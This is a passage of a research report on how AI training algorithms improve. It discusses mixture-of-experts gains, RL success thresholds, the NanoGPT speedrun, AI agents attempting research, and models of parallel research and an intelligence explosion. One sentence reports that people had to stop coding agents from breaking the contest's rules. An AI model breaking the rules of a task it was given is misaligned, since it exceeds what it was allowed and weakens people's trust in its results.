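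The coefficients in their formula imply that the gain grows by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain would be a little over 4-fold, compared with 20-fold in Krajewski and colleagues' estimate. Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that they tuned the training settings separately for each level of compute, which Krajewski and colleagues did not, and that they used a larger fraction of the experts for each token. The lower estimate seems safer because it has passed a test at the scale in question, while the 40-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the runs it is based on.

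The two groups agree much better on how fast the gain grows. A rise from 20-fold to 40-fold over five tenfold increases is growth of about 15% per tenfold increase. Both rates are small next to the 2.4-fold growth of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Under some conditions, adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged, so the gain would hardly grow at all.

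Mixtures of experts are scale-dependent, but they did not have to wait for huge training runs. Tian and colleagues' formula still gives an almost threefold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less compute than the original Transformer experiments used. Memory is a more likely obstacle. A computer has to store all 17.5 billion weights even though it uses only 0.85 billion at a time, and if the experts sit on different chips, the chips need fast connections. Sanderson and colleagues give this as one reason for calling the method compute-dependent.

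### Why reinforcement learning needs a capable base model

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a clearer threshold. DeepSeek's method favours answers that beat the average of their group, so if every answer in a group is wrong, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing. If each answer has a chance p of being right, the chance that a group of n contains at least one right answer is

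1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance of a right answer in a group of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

A model that is right once in ten thousand attempts would waste more than 600 groups for each group it could learn from. This threshold is sharp for long problems. On a problem that takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about 0.1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about 35% of the time. Steady improvement in the base model can therefore take this kind of training from impractical to practical quite quickly.

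The method needs some initial success. More pretraining compute is one way to raise the success rate, but researchers can also begin with easier questions or with worked examples of long reasoning, as Moonshot did for Kimi k1.5.

Forethought describes several studies in which small models learned too narrow a range of behaviours from reinforcement learning and stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones. It calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training that also differ between models. Reinforcement learning may also help models most with unfamiliar kinds of task, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

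A method whose gains level off sooner in small models is also different from one that doesn't improve them at all. If small models improve somewhat, researchers with little compute could have discovered that the method works, even if they had no use for the result. Epoch AI thinks that human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, although people could have had both ideas before larger models existed, or did have them.

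### Pools of methods that compute opens

Forethought generalizes from cases like these. If most improvements depend on scale, each increase in compute makes new methods worth having, and researchers explore them faster as more of them have enough compute for runs of the necessary size. If most improvements worked equally well at any scale, researchers would be drawing from a fixed set, and more compute would only let them run more experiments.

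Once there is enough compute for a method to work, further growth in compute also makes the method easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which the Transformer was still undiscovered in 2026. A badly built Transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times, so even a clumsy first attempt would reveal the advantage. At small scale, a poor implementation could have hidden it.

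One implication is that progress should be slower than the record suggests if compute stops growing, because part of past progress came from growing compute. Using an extrapolation from Gundlach and colleagues' work, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed level, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

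But the pool of methods open at today's level of compute could be much larger than earlier ones, or contain more valuable methods, and researchers may have explored only a small part of it. Progress could then continue quickly for some time after compute stopped growing. Forethought leans towards thinking that larger scales leave more room for improvement, partly by analogy with human brains, which are roughly scaled-up primate brains but can do things that no other primate's can. That analogy gives no estimate of how much is in the pool, and nobody can measure it in advance.

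### Whether hardware made the sequence

If groups of advances become possible only as computers get faster, their historical order may be poor evidence of which ideas needed which. Suppose there are twelve results, each taking one person a month, and none needs any of the others. Four are possible immediately, four more after twelve months and the last four after twenty-four, when computers are fast enough. One person would finish in 28 months. Four people would finish in 25, and adding more people wouldn't shorten that. The dates would show three generations of methods, each of which would appear to build on the last, even though no result depended on another. With enough compute from the start, twelve people could have finished in a month.

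Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for language models because the compute used to train notable models grew steadily, by about 4.1-fold a year, and so was correlated with time. Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", as summarized in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argued more broadly that breakthroughs had historically come more often from simple methods that could use additional compute than from attempts to build human knowledge into systems.

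The long gap between the LSTM and the first successful translators built from it fits this reading, as does Karpathy's finding that some later inventions would have been no use at the scale of 1989. The later advances in the chain fit it less well. RMSNorm appeared in 2019, but its experiments ran on slower hardware than AdamW's had two years earlier (329 TFLOP/s). Rotary encoding appeared in 2021, and its experiments ran on hardware a sixteenth as fast as what another project on Barnett's list had used in 2018. A lack of compute can't have delayed either of them.

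The Transformer is the most important case because most of the later advances depend on it. Its smaller version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. The two processors used for AlexNet in 2012 had a combined peak speed of about 3 TFLOP/s, so they could have trained it in twelve days at full speed, or perhaps several weeks in practice. All the experiments that Barnett counted for the paper would have taken them about five months at full speed, which is slow but possible with a few more processors. The benefit would have been easy to see even in very small models, where Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of about 8-fold over the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but these figures suggest that a lack of compute did not keep people from finding it between 2012 and 2017, when attention, or the idea of relying on it alone, was still missing.

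Even where an advance had to wait for more compute, earlier ideas may have led companies to pay for that compute. OpenAI used the scaling laws to plan GPT-3, and a company is more likely to pay for a large run if an earlier one succeeded. Spending on the innovations Barnett studied grew much faster than compute prices fell, which is consistent with this explanation. Some later methods would then still depend on earlier results, but indirectly, through the spending those results encouraged.

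Two dates for each method would help show whether ideas or hardware limited progress: when its last necessary predecessor appeared, and when an ordinary laboratory could first afford an experiment that would reveal its benefit. Ideas were the limit if methods tend to appear soon after the first date, and hardware was the limit if they tend to appear soon after the second, even when their predecessors are decades old. Finding the second date requires training the old and new methods at many levels of compute, with equal tuning, and recording the smallest run in which the difference exceeds the noise. It can't be found from papers alone, because people rarely publish small experiments that found no difference.

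Another test would be to study laboratories whose compute stops growing while other laboratories get more. If they keep finding methods that work at their own scale, the supply of ideas doesn't depend on new hardware. The comparison would have to exclude methods they learned from better-equipped rivals, which is hard because everyone reads the same papers.

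## The NanoGPT speedrun as a complete record of successive improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, documents the steps between old and new methods much more fully than most papers do. Every record since the contest began in May 2024 has its own code, timings and a note on what changed. In *modded-nanogpt*, Keller Jordan sets the task of training a network to a loss of at most 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. That loss is roughly equivalent to guessing among 27 equally likely tokens. He chose that target to match Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and took 45 minutes to train.

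Contestants start from the code of the current record. They can change the network, the optimizer and the software, but not the data. Machines differ slightly in speed, so contestants time the old and new code on the same one. In an example from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but a contestant's machine took 86.74 seconds with the old code and 86.22 with the new. Subtracting the 0.52-second difference from the official record gave a new record of 85.58 seconds.

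As in Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 network, the order of the changes affects how much each one appears to help.

### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026, METR published a classification of 77 records set by 36 contributors. It made the classification with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The shares in the table are calculated using logarithms, as in the accounting of efficiency gains.

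| Origin of the idea | Example | Speed-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | The FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | A pattern of shortcuts from an image network called U-net | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 | 14% |

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones were inventions. METR concludes that contestants spent the early months catching up with published research and then increasingly had to find new ideas.

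Most of the imported ideas did not depend on an earlier record. Rotary encoding and normalized queries and keys predate the contest, so a large enough group could have tried them on the first day. Contestants had to wait for outsiders to develop some other imports. Record 12 cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a tool for efficient attention patterns that appeared in August 2024, three months into the contest. The 6.7-fold gain from imports shows how quickly contestants could work through a backlog of known methods, but not how quickly researchers elsewhere could have developed them.

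METR also rated how hard each idea was to find. Contributions it called shallow or moderate gave about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up, and deeper ones gave the remaining factor of about 1.5. But the FlexAttention record counts as an easy step because the difficult work of building the tool happened outside the contest.

These labels are judgement calls. Muon uses a calculation that mathematicians have known for decades, and its updates resemble those of the 2018 optimizer Shampoo, so another judge might call it an adaptation. Reclassifying that record would cut inventions' gain from 1.6-fold to about 1.3-fold and raise adaptations' gain from 3.0-fold to about 3.8-fold. Imports would still have contributed the most.

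### Muon and the methods built on it

Unlike Adam, Muon treats a layer's weights as one matrix. Like SGD with momentum, it keeps a running average of gradients, M, but it changes M before using it to update the weights.

A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches vectors in different directions. A few of M's singular values are usually much larger than the rest, so an ordinary step mostly changes the weights in a few directions. Muon makes the singular values roughly equal, which gives the weaker directions a similar share of the step.

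Calculating the singular values directly would be slow. Muon scales M down so that none of them exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats the following update five times:

new X = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X.

This changes each singular value s separately:

new s = 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵.

After five rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes about 0.77 and one of 0.01 becomes about 0.70, so two values that differed by a factor of 50 end up nearly the same. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Contestants use Muon for the matrices inside the network and a form of Adam for the remaining weights.

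*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Muon optimizer improved the speed record 1.35-fold. Record 3, which introduced Muon, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26-fold speed-up. Record 4 improved the optimizer and cut the time to 22.3 minutes, for a combined speed-up of 1.41-fold.

Record 6 divided Muon's extra calculations among the eight chips, and record 20 grouped them into batches. Neither change would have made sense without Muon. But dividing the work among chips doesn't obviously need the improvements in record 4, so these records may be separate branches from Muon rather than a chain of four.

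Muon's later variants have a similar dependency structure. NorMuon evens out the size of an update's rows after the five rounds, while MuonEq normalizes the matrix before them. Both depend on Muon but not on each other. Nobody could work on these methods until Muon existed, but after that several people could try different variants at the same time.

### The order of the records and the order of need

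The contest's records form a single sequence because each contestant must beat the latest time and starts from the latest code, even if the new idea has nothing to do with the previous one. If each record had needed the one before it, extra people could have sped up the contest only by finishing each step sooner.

The descriptions of the records suggest a much looser structure. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) lists the first 21 records, beginning with Karpathy's 45-minute run. The table groups the other 20 by the part they changed. This grouping is our own, based on short descriptions, and several records also included smaller changes.

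| Part | Records that changed it |
|---|---|
| Muon | 3 introduced it, 4 improved it, 6 divided its work among the chips, 20 grouped the work into batches |
| Which tokens attention can reach | 12 adopted FlexAttention, 13 widened the range during training, 16 changed the range in blocks, 20 mixed long and short ranges |
| Value embeddings, extra vectors for each token that go straight into attention | 14 added them, 15 rearranged them, 16 split them, 17 removed some |
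| Limit on the size of the output scores | 9 introduced it, 18 lowered it |
| Other changes | 2, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 19, 21 |

The last row includes rotary encoding with a better step size (2), a different activation function (5), a newer version of PyTorch (7), separate weights for reading and writing tokens (8), less precise numbers (10 and 19), extra shortcuts (11) and a smaller batch (21). Contestants could probably have made most of these changes in any order. Separating the weights didn't require the newer PyTorch, for example, and using less precise numbers didn't require separate weights.

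A few records built on earlier ones. FlexAttention needed a version of PyTorch at least as new as the one in record 7, and record 15 arranged the value embeddings in the same U-net pattern that record 11 had used for shortcuts.

The longest chain in the table has five records (7, 12, 13, 16 and 17) if each change to a part needed the previous change to it, or three (7, 12 and 13) if each change needed only the record that introduced the part. If every record took equally long, an unlimited number of teams could have finished the 20 records 4 to 6.7 times as fast as one team. This is close to the limits for Rainbow and DeepSeek-V4, and well above the 1.8 for the famous advances that led to reasoning models.

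Changes to settings are hard to place in a graph like this because they don't need any particular predecessor, yet may not have helped if made earlier. Record 21 used a smaller batch, which was an improvement only for the network and optimizer of the time. The same batch size might have brought no benefit in 2024. Settings have to be tuned again whenever enough other things have changed.

A better test would add the same changes in several orders and measure each one's effect every time. flukeskywalker has started a project, *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, to rearrange the contest's ingredients, mainly to provide stronger and simpler baselines. Even a partial set of such runs would take little compute compared with most research on language models, because the slowest version takes only 45 minutes.

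### Hours of work and months of waiting

Contestants took nearly two years to reach 1.43 minutes, but they spent very little of that time waiting for training runs. Running all 77 records once, one after another, would take less than seven hours. Contestants had to run each version several times to confirm that a gain was real, and they tried far more versions than they submitted, but most of their work was still looking for improvements.

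In July 2026, METR estimated how much work the contest had taken. It interviewed two prolific contestants about six records, which together cut the training time by 9.8%. The contestants had spent about 142 hours on them, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the hours behind every record. The model's total for the same six was too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. This gave a total of about 1,650 hours for 82 records up to April 2026.

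At 40 hours a week, 1,650 hours is about 41 weeks of work for one person. Spread over 23 months, that averages less than half a full-time worker. Waiting for predecessors can't have set the contest's pace, because nobody was working on it for most of that time.

The estimate is rough. One contestant reported spending 40 hours on a record when the language model's estimate was 7, and METR thinks it has probably undercounted the time people spent reading and discussing ideas. But even if the true figure were twice as high, the work on the contest would still have amounted to less than that of one full-time worker.

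The contestants spent most of their time on attempts that failed. Record 58 introduced paired-head attention, a new form of attention, after its inventor had tried around 30 ideas over about three days. Several people could have shared that search. More hardware would have helped too, since the inventor usually ran experiments one at a time on a single graphics processor to save money. Yet one of the two contestants told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

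The list of records omits nearly all of these failures, so the limits of 4 and 6.7, like the one for the famous advances, understate how much of the work people could have done at once. But the limits could also overstate it if newcomers are not as good as existing contributors. Ten of the 38 contributors to the 82 records produced 90% of the speed-up.

Finding improvements also became more expensive. METR estimates that each 1% improvement cost around $200 of labour, at $150 an hour, before about record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. The main reason is probably that contestants shifted from importing ideas to inventing them, which took about eight times as many hours for the same gain. However, the cost of each 1% hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This is mild evidence that contestants had not used up most of the available improvements, but the range is too short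 to support a much stronger conclusion.

### Progress of about 1.6-fold a year

A 31-fold speed-up in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. This greatly overstates the pace of research, because contestants began with a design from 2019 and quickly added methods that others had found since.

Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers, used the contest to estimate progress since GPT-2. He spread the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and got about 1.6-fold a year. According to METR, a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill found that the amount of calculation fell at a similar rate. Gundlach also found that contestants saved time almost entirely by doing fewer calculations, and that better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold.

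His earlier experiments imply almost the same yearly rate for small training runs between 2012 and 2023. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because only the experiments included the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. For the years that both cover, 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a gain of about 2.9-fold, while the contest's average rate implies 6.8-fold. Some of the contest's methods may work only for this task, or the experiments may not have captured some improvements.

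The small model and short runs limit which methods can win. A current run has only about 1,500 steps, which is too few for an optimizer that averages gradients over tens of thousands of steps to help. Methods that help only at large scale can't win either, and some winning methods may not help large models. The contest is evidence about improvements that people can test in a few minutes, which are probably easier to work on in parallel than those that need a long run.

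Some of the contest's results matter elsewhere. Large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with the Muon optimizer. Karpathy wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that he took many of nanochat's improvements from the contest's code. Such successes are easier to notice than failures, since larger projects may have tried the contest's other methods and dropped them without reporting it.

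### Agents that start from the previous record

If having the right predecessor were the main obstacle to an advance, a capable researcher who was given it should soon find the next step. Zhao and colleagues tested language models on 19 of the contest's steps. They gave each agent the code of one record and asked it to make training faster, sometimes with hints about what the next record had changed. They measured the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

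(old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time).

For the step that introduced Muon, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, an agent that reached 28.8 minutes would score 40%.

Without hints, no combination of model and search method recovered more than 20% of the gain on average. A description of the change in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, raised the best model, o3-mini, to about 40%. With every kind of hint and the best search method, it reached 46%. These agents had the predecessor and a detailed description of the next step but still achieved less than half of the gain, so implementing an idea was a large part of the difficulty.

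Zhao and colleagues also made o3-mini build on its own code instead of returning to the human version after each step. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second step from the human code, it recovered about 60%, so its results depended heavily on the quality of the code it inherited. The experiment doesn't show whether the new methods needed the missing parts or whether the agent's code had become harder to change.

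The models in that test date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones do much better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked on a separate track of the contest. In this track, contestants try to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimizer, its settings and the initial weights. They usually start from the Muon optimizer.

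The agents completed about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 hours of processor time. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

Prime Intellect also tried a version in which the agents had to check that every idea was new. The agents produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. The successful runs combined and tuned methods that people had already published. One of these methods, another variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, became part of both agents' best systems. Claude Code found it only because someone had to restart the agent, which then looked at the latest public submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

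Codex tested MuonEq, the closest relative of NorMuon, about 74 hours after it first tested NorMuon. The delay came from the agent's search order rather than any dependency between the methods, so a second team could have tried MuonEq during those three days.

In July 2026, METR reported its own tests, which used the main contest. It gave six models up to $10,000 each and started them from record 78, at 85.56 seconds. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found improvements of about 1.5% and 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of their ideas were good enough to accept, though few were very original. Recursive, an AI company, has had more success. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports that the company's system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

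In earlier tests that started from record 12, METR found that some models already knew about later records. Opus 4.7 referred to "known speedrun improvements" and applied the change from record 14. A model that remembers a later record is recalling the next step instead of working it out from the previous one, so tests that start from old records probably overstate agents' ability. The models showed no knowledge of records after record 78.

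### Agents without access to new human records

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models on the optimizer track, this time without internet access. The baseline needed 3,290 steps and the latest human claim was 2,600. Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of that gap with 2,726 steps, and Opus 5 came next with 2,920. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones.

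GPT-5.5's results allow a rough comparison between the two experiments. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read human submissions, but only to 3,234 in August, when it had no internet access. This suggests that recent human work helped it a lot. The difference exaggerates the effect, though, because the August run lasted only about a day, while in May the agent could build on its own earlier results and on Claude Code's.

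Fable 5 got further without the internet than either agent did with it in May. A better model evidently needs less help from recent work, but it may also remember more published research from training. The runs show that Fable 5 didn't need to see the newest submissions, but they don't show that it could have managed without the research behind them.

Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but they had learned from many of the same papers and programs. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that the ideas were ready to be found than agreement among 18 independent researchers would be. The shared material also limits the benefit of running more models, because many would repeat the same search. The best runs differed from the others in how carefully the models tested weak results and returned to ideas that had failed earlier.

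### What pruning removed

A list of records makes every accepted method look as if it contributed to the final result, even if it later stopped being useful. Prime Intellect checked for this in May by removing one part at a time from the agents' systems. For Claude Code's last system, thoroughly removing parts and adjusting settings saved about 20 training steps, because some parts were making the system worse. Pruning accounted for only about 5% of all runs.

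Codex's final system kept a simplified form of NorMuon and another variant, Soft-Muon. Claude Code had switched both off by the end and still needed 20 fewer steps. Neither method was therefore necessary for performance at that level, although an agent may have learned something from using them earlier.

The August runs included clearer cases. Kimi K3 deleted two methods that had produced its previous record, after a new form of normalization made them useless. If K3 had found the normalization first, it might never have needed the other two methods, but a critical path drawn from its records would include them.

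Pruning can also remove too much, because some changes work only together. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together. Contestants who submit one change at a time would miss such a pair, since neither change could set a record by itself.

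## How models of research turn dependencies into limits on parallel work

Economists who model research rarely draw dependency graphs. They usually compress everything that limits parallel work into one number, the parallelization exponent λ. In the standard equation, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also uses, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

S^λ · A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of training algorithms. S is now the number of researchers working at the same time, not the length of the critical path. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as technology advances. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once A has doubled. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by 41% if λ is 0.5.

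The economist Charles Jones proposed the model behind this equation. Earlier models had predicted that growth would speed up as countries employed more researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this. In his model, steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing.

His reason for a λ below 1 was that when more people work at once, more of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, and a race between firms for one patent is a typical example. Waiting for a predecessor is a different problem, because better coordination can prevent duplication but can't let a team use a result that no one has obtained yet.

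The difference matters most for very large teams. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. The equation allows this speedup to grow without limit, but a critical path caps it. The table compares the two for a field whose total work is 50 times as long as its critical path.

| Researchers | Speed-up if λ is 0.5 | Most that the dependency graph allows |
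|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

Below 2,500 people, the equation predicts slower progress than the graph allows, because the graph's limit assumes perfect coordination. Above 2,500, the equation predicts speeds above that limit. Someone who had only seen teams of up to a few hundred people might find that λ = 0.5 fitted well and see no sign of the limit. The comparison is inexact, since the graph covers a fixed set of results and the equation describes progress that never ends.

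Duplication alone is also hard to describe with a constant λ. In the Poisson model of independent discovery, each doubling of the number of researchers increases discoveries by a smaller percentage than the last. The effective λ for a doubling is 0.96 when researchers are scarce, 0.45 when each problem starts with one discoverer on average, and 0.18 when it starts with two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from Jones's model but lets the exponents vary for reasons like this.

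### A ceiling that technology can raise

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to the lack of a ceiling on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. He imagines a project to make a robot factory produce robots faster. The factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, however many of today's engineers join the project, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line could raise this limit by letting them test many changes at once.

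He calls such tools parallelization technology, and treats the research that a field can actually use as the scarcer of two inputs:

effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology).

Research inputs include people, AI systems and computers. Parallelization technology is anything that helps people divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. The simulator turns a chain of dependent tests into separate tests that can run at the same time.

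Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit. Automated research could reverse this. If better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again, their number could grow much faster than anyone's ability to organize them. Progress that keeps accelerating through such a loop is often called an intelligence explosion.

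Invented numbers make his three cases easier to see. Suppose that each 1% improvement in technology makes ideas harder to find, so that effective research must also rise by 1% to keep the growth rate steady. Suppose also that the same improvement lets the chips run 1.5% more AI researchers. The outcome then depends on how much that improvement raises parallelization technology.

| Rise in parallelization technology | Growth rate after technology has doubled | Result |
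|---|---|---|
| 1.5% or more | 1.41 times as high | The usual explosion |
| 1.2% | 1.15 times as high | A slower explosion |
| 1% | unchanged | Ordinary exponential growth |

If the two inputs start at the same level and technology initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the equations reach infinity after two years in the top row, after five years in the middle row, and never in the bottom row. The infinities aren't literal forecasts, but the differences between rows show how much a forecast's timing depends on the figures in the left-hand column.

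AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time rise in the ceiling, but not to remove it. Identical copies also share their biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He concludes only that parallelization may or may not delay an explosion, and that we can't tell which from past growth rates.

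### Experiments with more and more agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools move the point at which extra agents stop helping.

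Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran a similar experiment, though not on the speedrun. They gave up to 100 copies of a fairly small model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

Twenty independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 did. A single team that shared notes worked well at smaller sizes, but its score fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried such large teams. On each of those tasks, 100 agents did better when split into ten equal teams than when they worked as a single one, with margins between 8% and 30%. Across the 12 tasks, the ten teams beat 100 independent agents by 27% on average.

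Statistics explains part of this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N independent attempts is on average about

mean + spread × √(2 ln N).

Increasing the number of agents from 100 to 10,000 raises the square root only from 3.0 to 4.3. Gains that grow this slowly do not follow a power law with a fixed exponent. These figures don't give a value for λ, though, because a score is not a rate of progress.

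Better coordination helps in some experiments. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with shared experience and specialized roles wrote graphics-chip code that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from independent agents. Wang and colleagues, however, found that teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three tasks but brought no gain on the task closest to the speedrun, improving the training of Karpathy's small language model, nanochat.

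*AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula to runs with one to eight agents over 72 hours, and it matched the data closely. But the paper chose a formula in which enough agents approach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short. Trammell disputes this assumption, and eight agents are too few to test it.

### A company with a week instead of a year

In 2025, researchers at the AI Futures Project and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI, compared three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured as chips multiplied by time.

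| Company | Time | Staff | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800, none better than today's median | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000, all world-class | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The researchers who made the comparison guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. From NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, the increase in time is similar to that between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and the increase in staff is larger. They therefore argued that this step should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess was twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly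 faster, has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where more time and staff stop helping much.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a shorter version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They say AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers were ten times slower. Those two changes have different effects in a dependency graph. In the field from the first table, cutting 500 well-organized people to 50 need not cause any delay, because only 50 could be useful at once. Making everyone think ten times as slowly would lengthen every search on the critical path.

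The SlowCorp article conceded that the two steps might not be symmetrical. At some extreme, researchers would already have done all the useful theory and chosen the best possible experiments, so further thinking would add little. The article found no particular reason to believe that companies are near that point. Companies may also have adapted to their present mix of staff and chips, so that a large move in either direction would be wasteful. The article doubted that this mattered much, since the compute used in research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet.

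A critic replied that this growth took more than a decade, which gave the field time to adapt. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per employee and too little time for a normal training run. A company that had always worked under these limits would have developed training methods that use far more chips at once and finish within a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much.

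This objection seems strong, and long training runs strengthen it. NormalCorp can do four consecutive three-month runs in a year. SlowCorp can't finish even one unless it finds a way to spread the run over many more chips. An automated company would gain no extra three-month runs in a calendar year, because its researchers would think faster but its chips would run no faster. Losing 98% of the time could therefore slow progress more than thinking 50 times as fast would speed it up.

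Another reader thought that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and preferred an estimate of tenfold. A defender of the larger figure answered that even with a λ of 0.4, about the most pessimistic value he had heard of, 50 times the staff would make research almost five times as fast, in addition to the gain from faster thinking. A third reader said both sides were guessing how wide or narrow the tree of technologies was. He suggested building toy dependency graphs, but the reply was sceptical.

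### Faster thinking and more copies

Faster thinking helps where extra workers can't, because it shortens the parts of a search that people can't divide among themselves. The earlier chain of four results takes one person 12 weeks of search and four weeks of experiments, and neither extra workers nor faster thinking shortens the experiments. Thirty people would need 4.4 weeks in total if they could divide each search perfectly, but 16 if they could not divide it at all. One researcher who thinks 30 times as fast would need 4.4 weeks in either case.

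In its interviews, Forethought combined the two changes in a scenario with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power grew as before. The five AI researchers estimated how quickly their field would then make progress that normally takes several years.

| Researcher | Normal time and new time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
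| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 |

All of these are below 30. If faster thinking had shortened every step, one fast copy of each employee would have given a thirtyfold speed-up. But most of the researchers expected to wait for experiments. Treating the scenario as a 900-fold increase in S would give a λ of about 0.10 for a twofold speed-up and 0.44 for a twentyfold one. These figures don't measure λ, however, because they reflect the wait for chips as well as the difficulty of dividing work.

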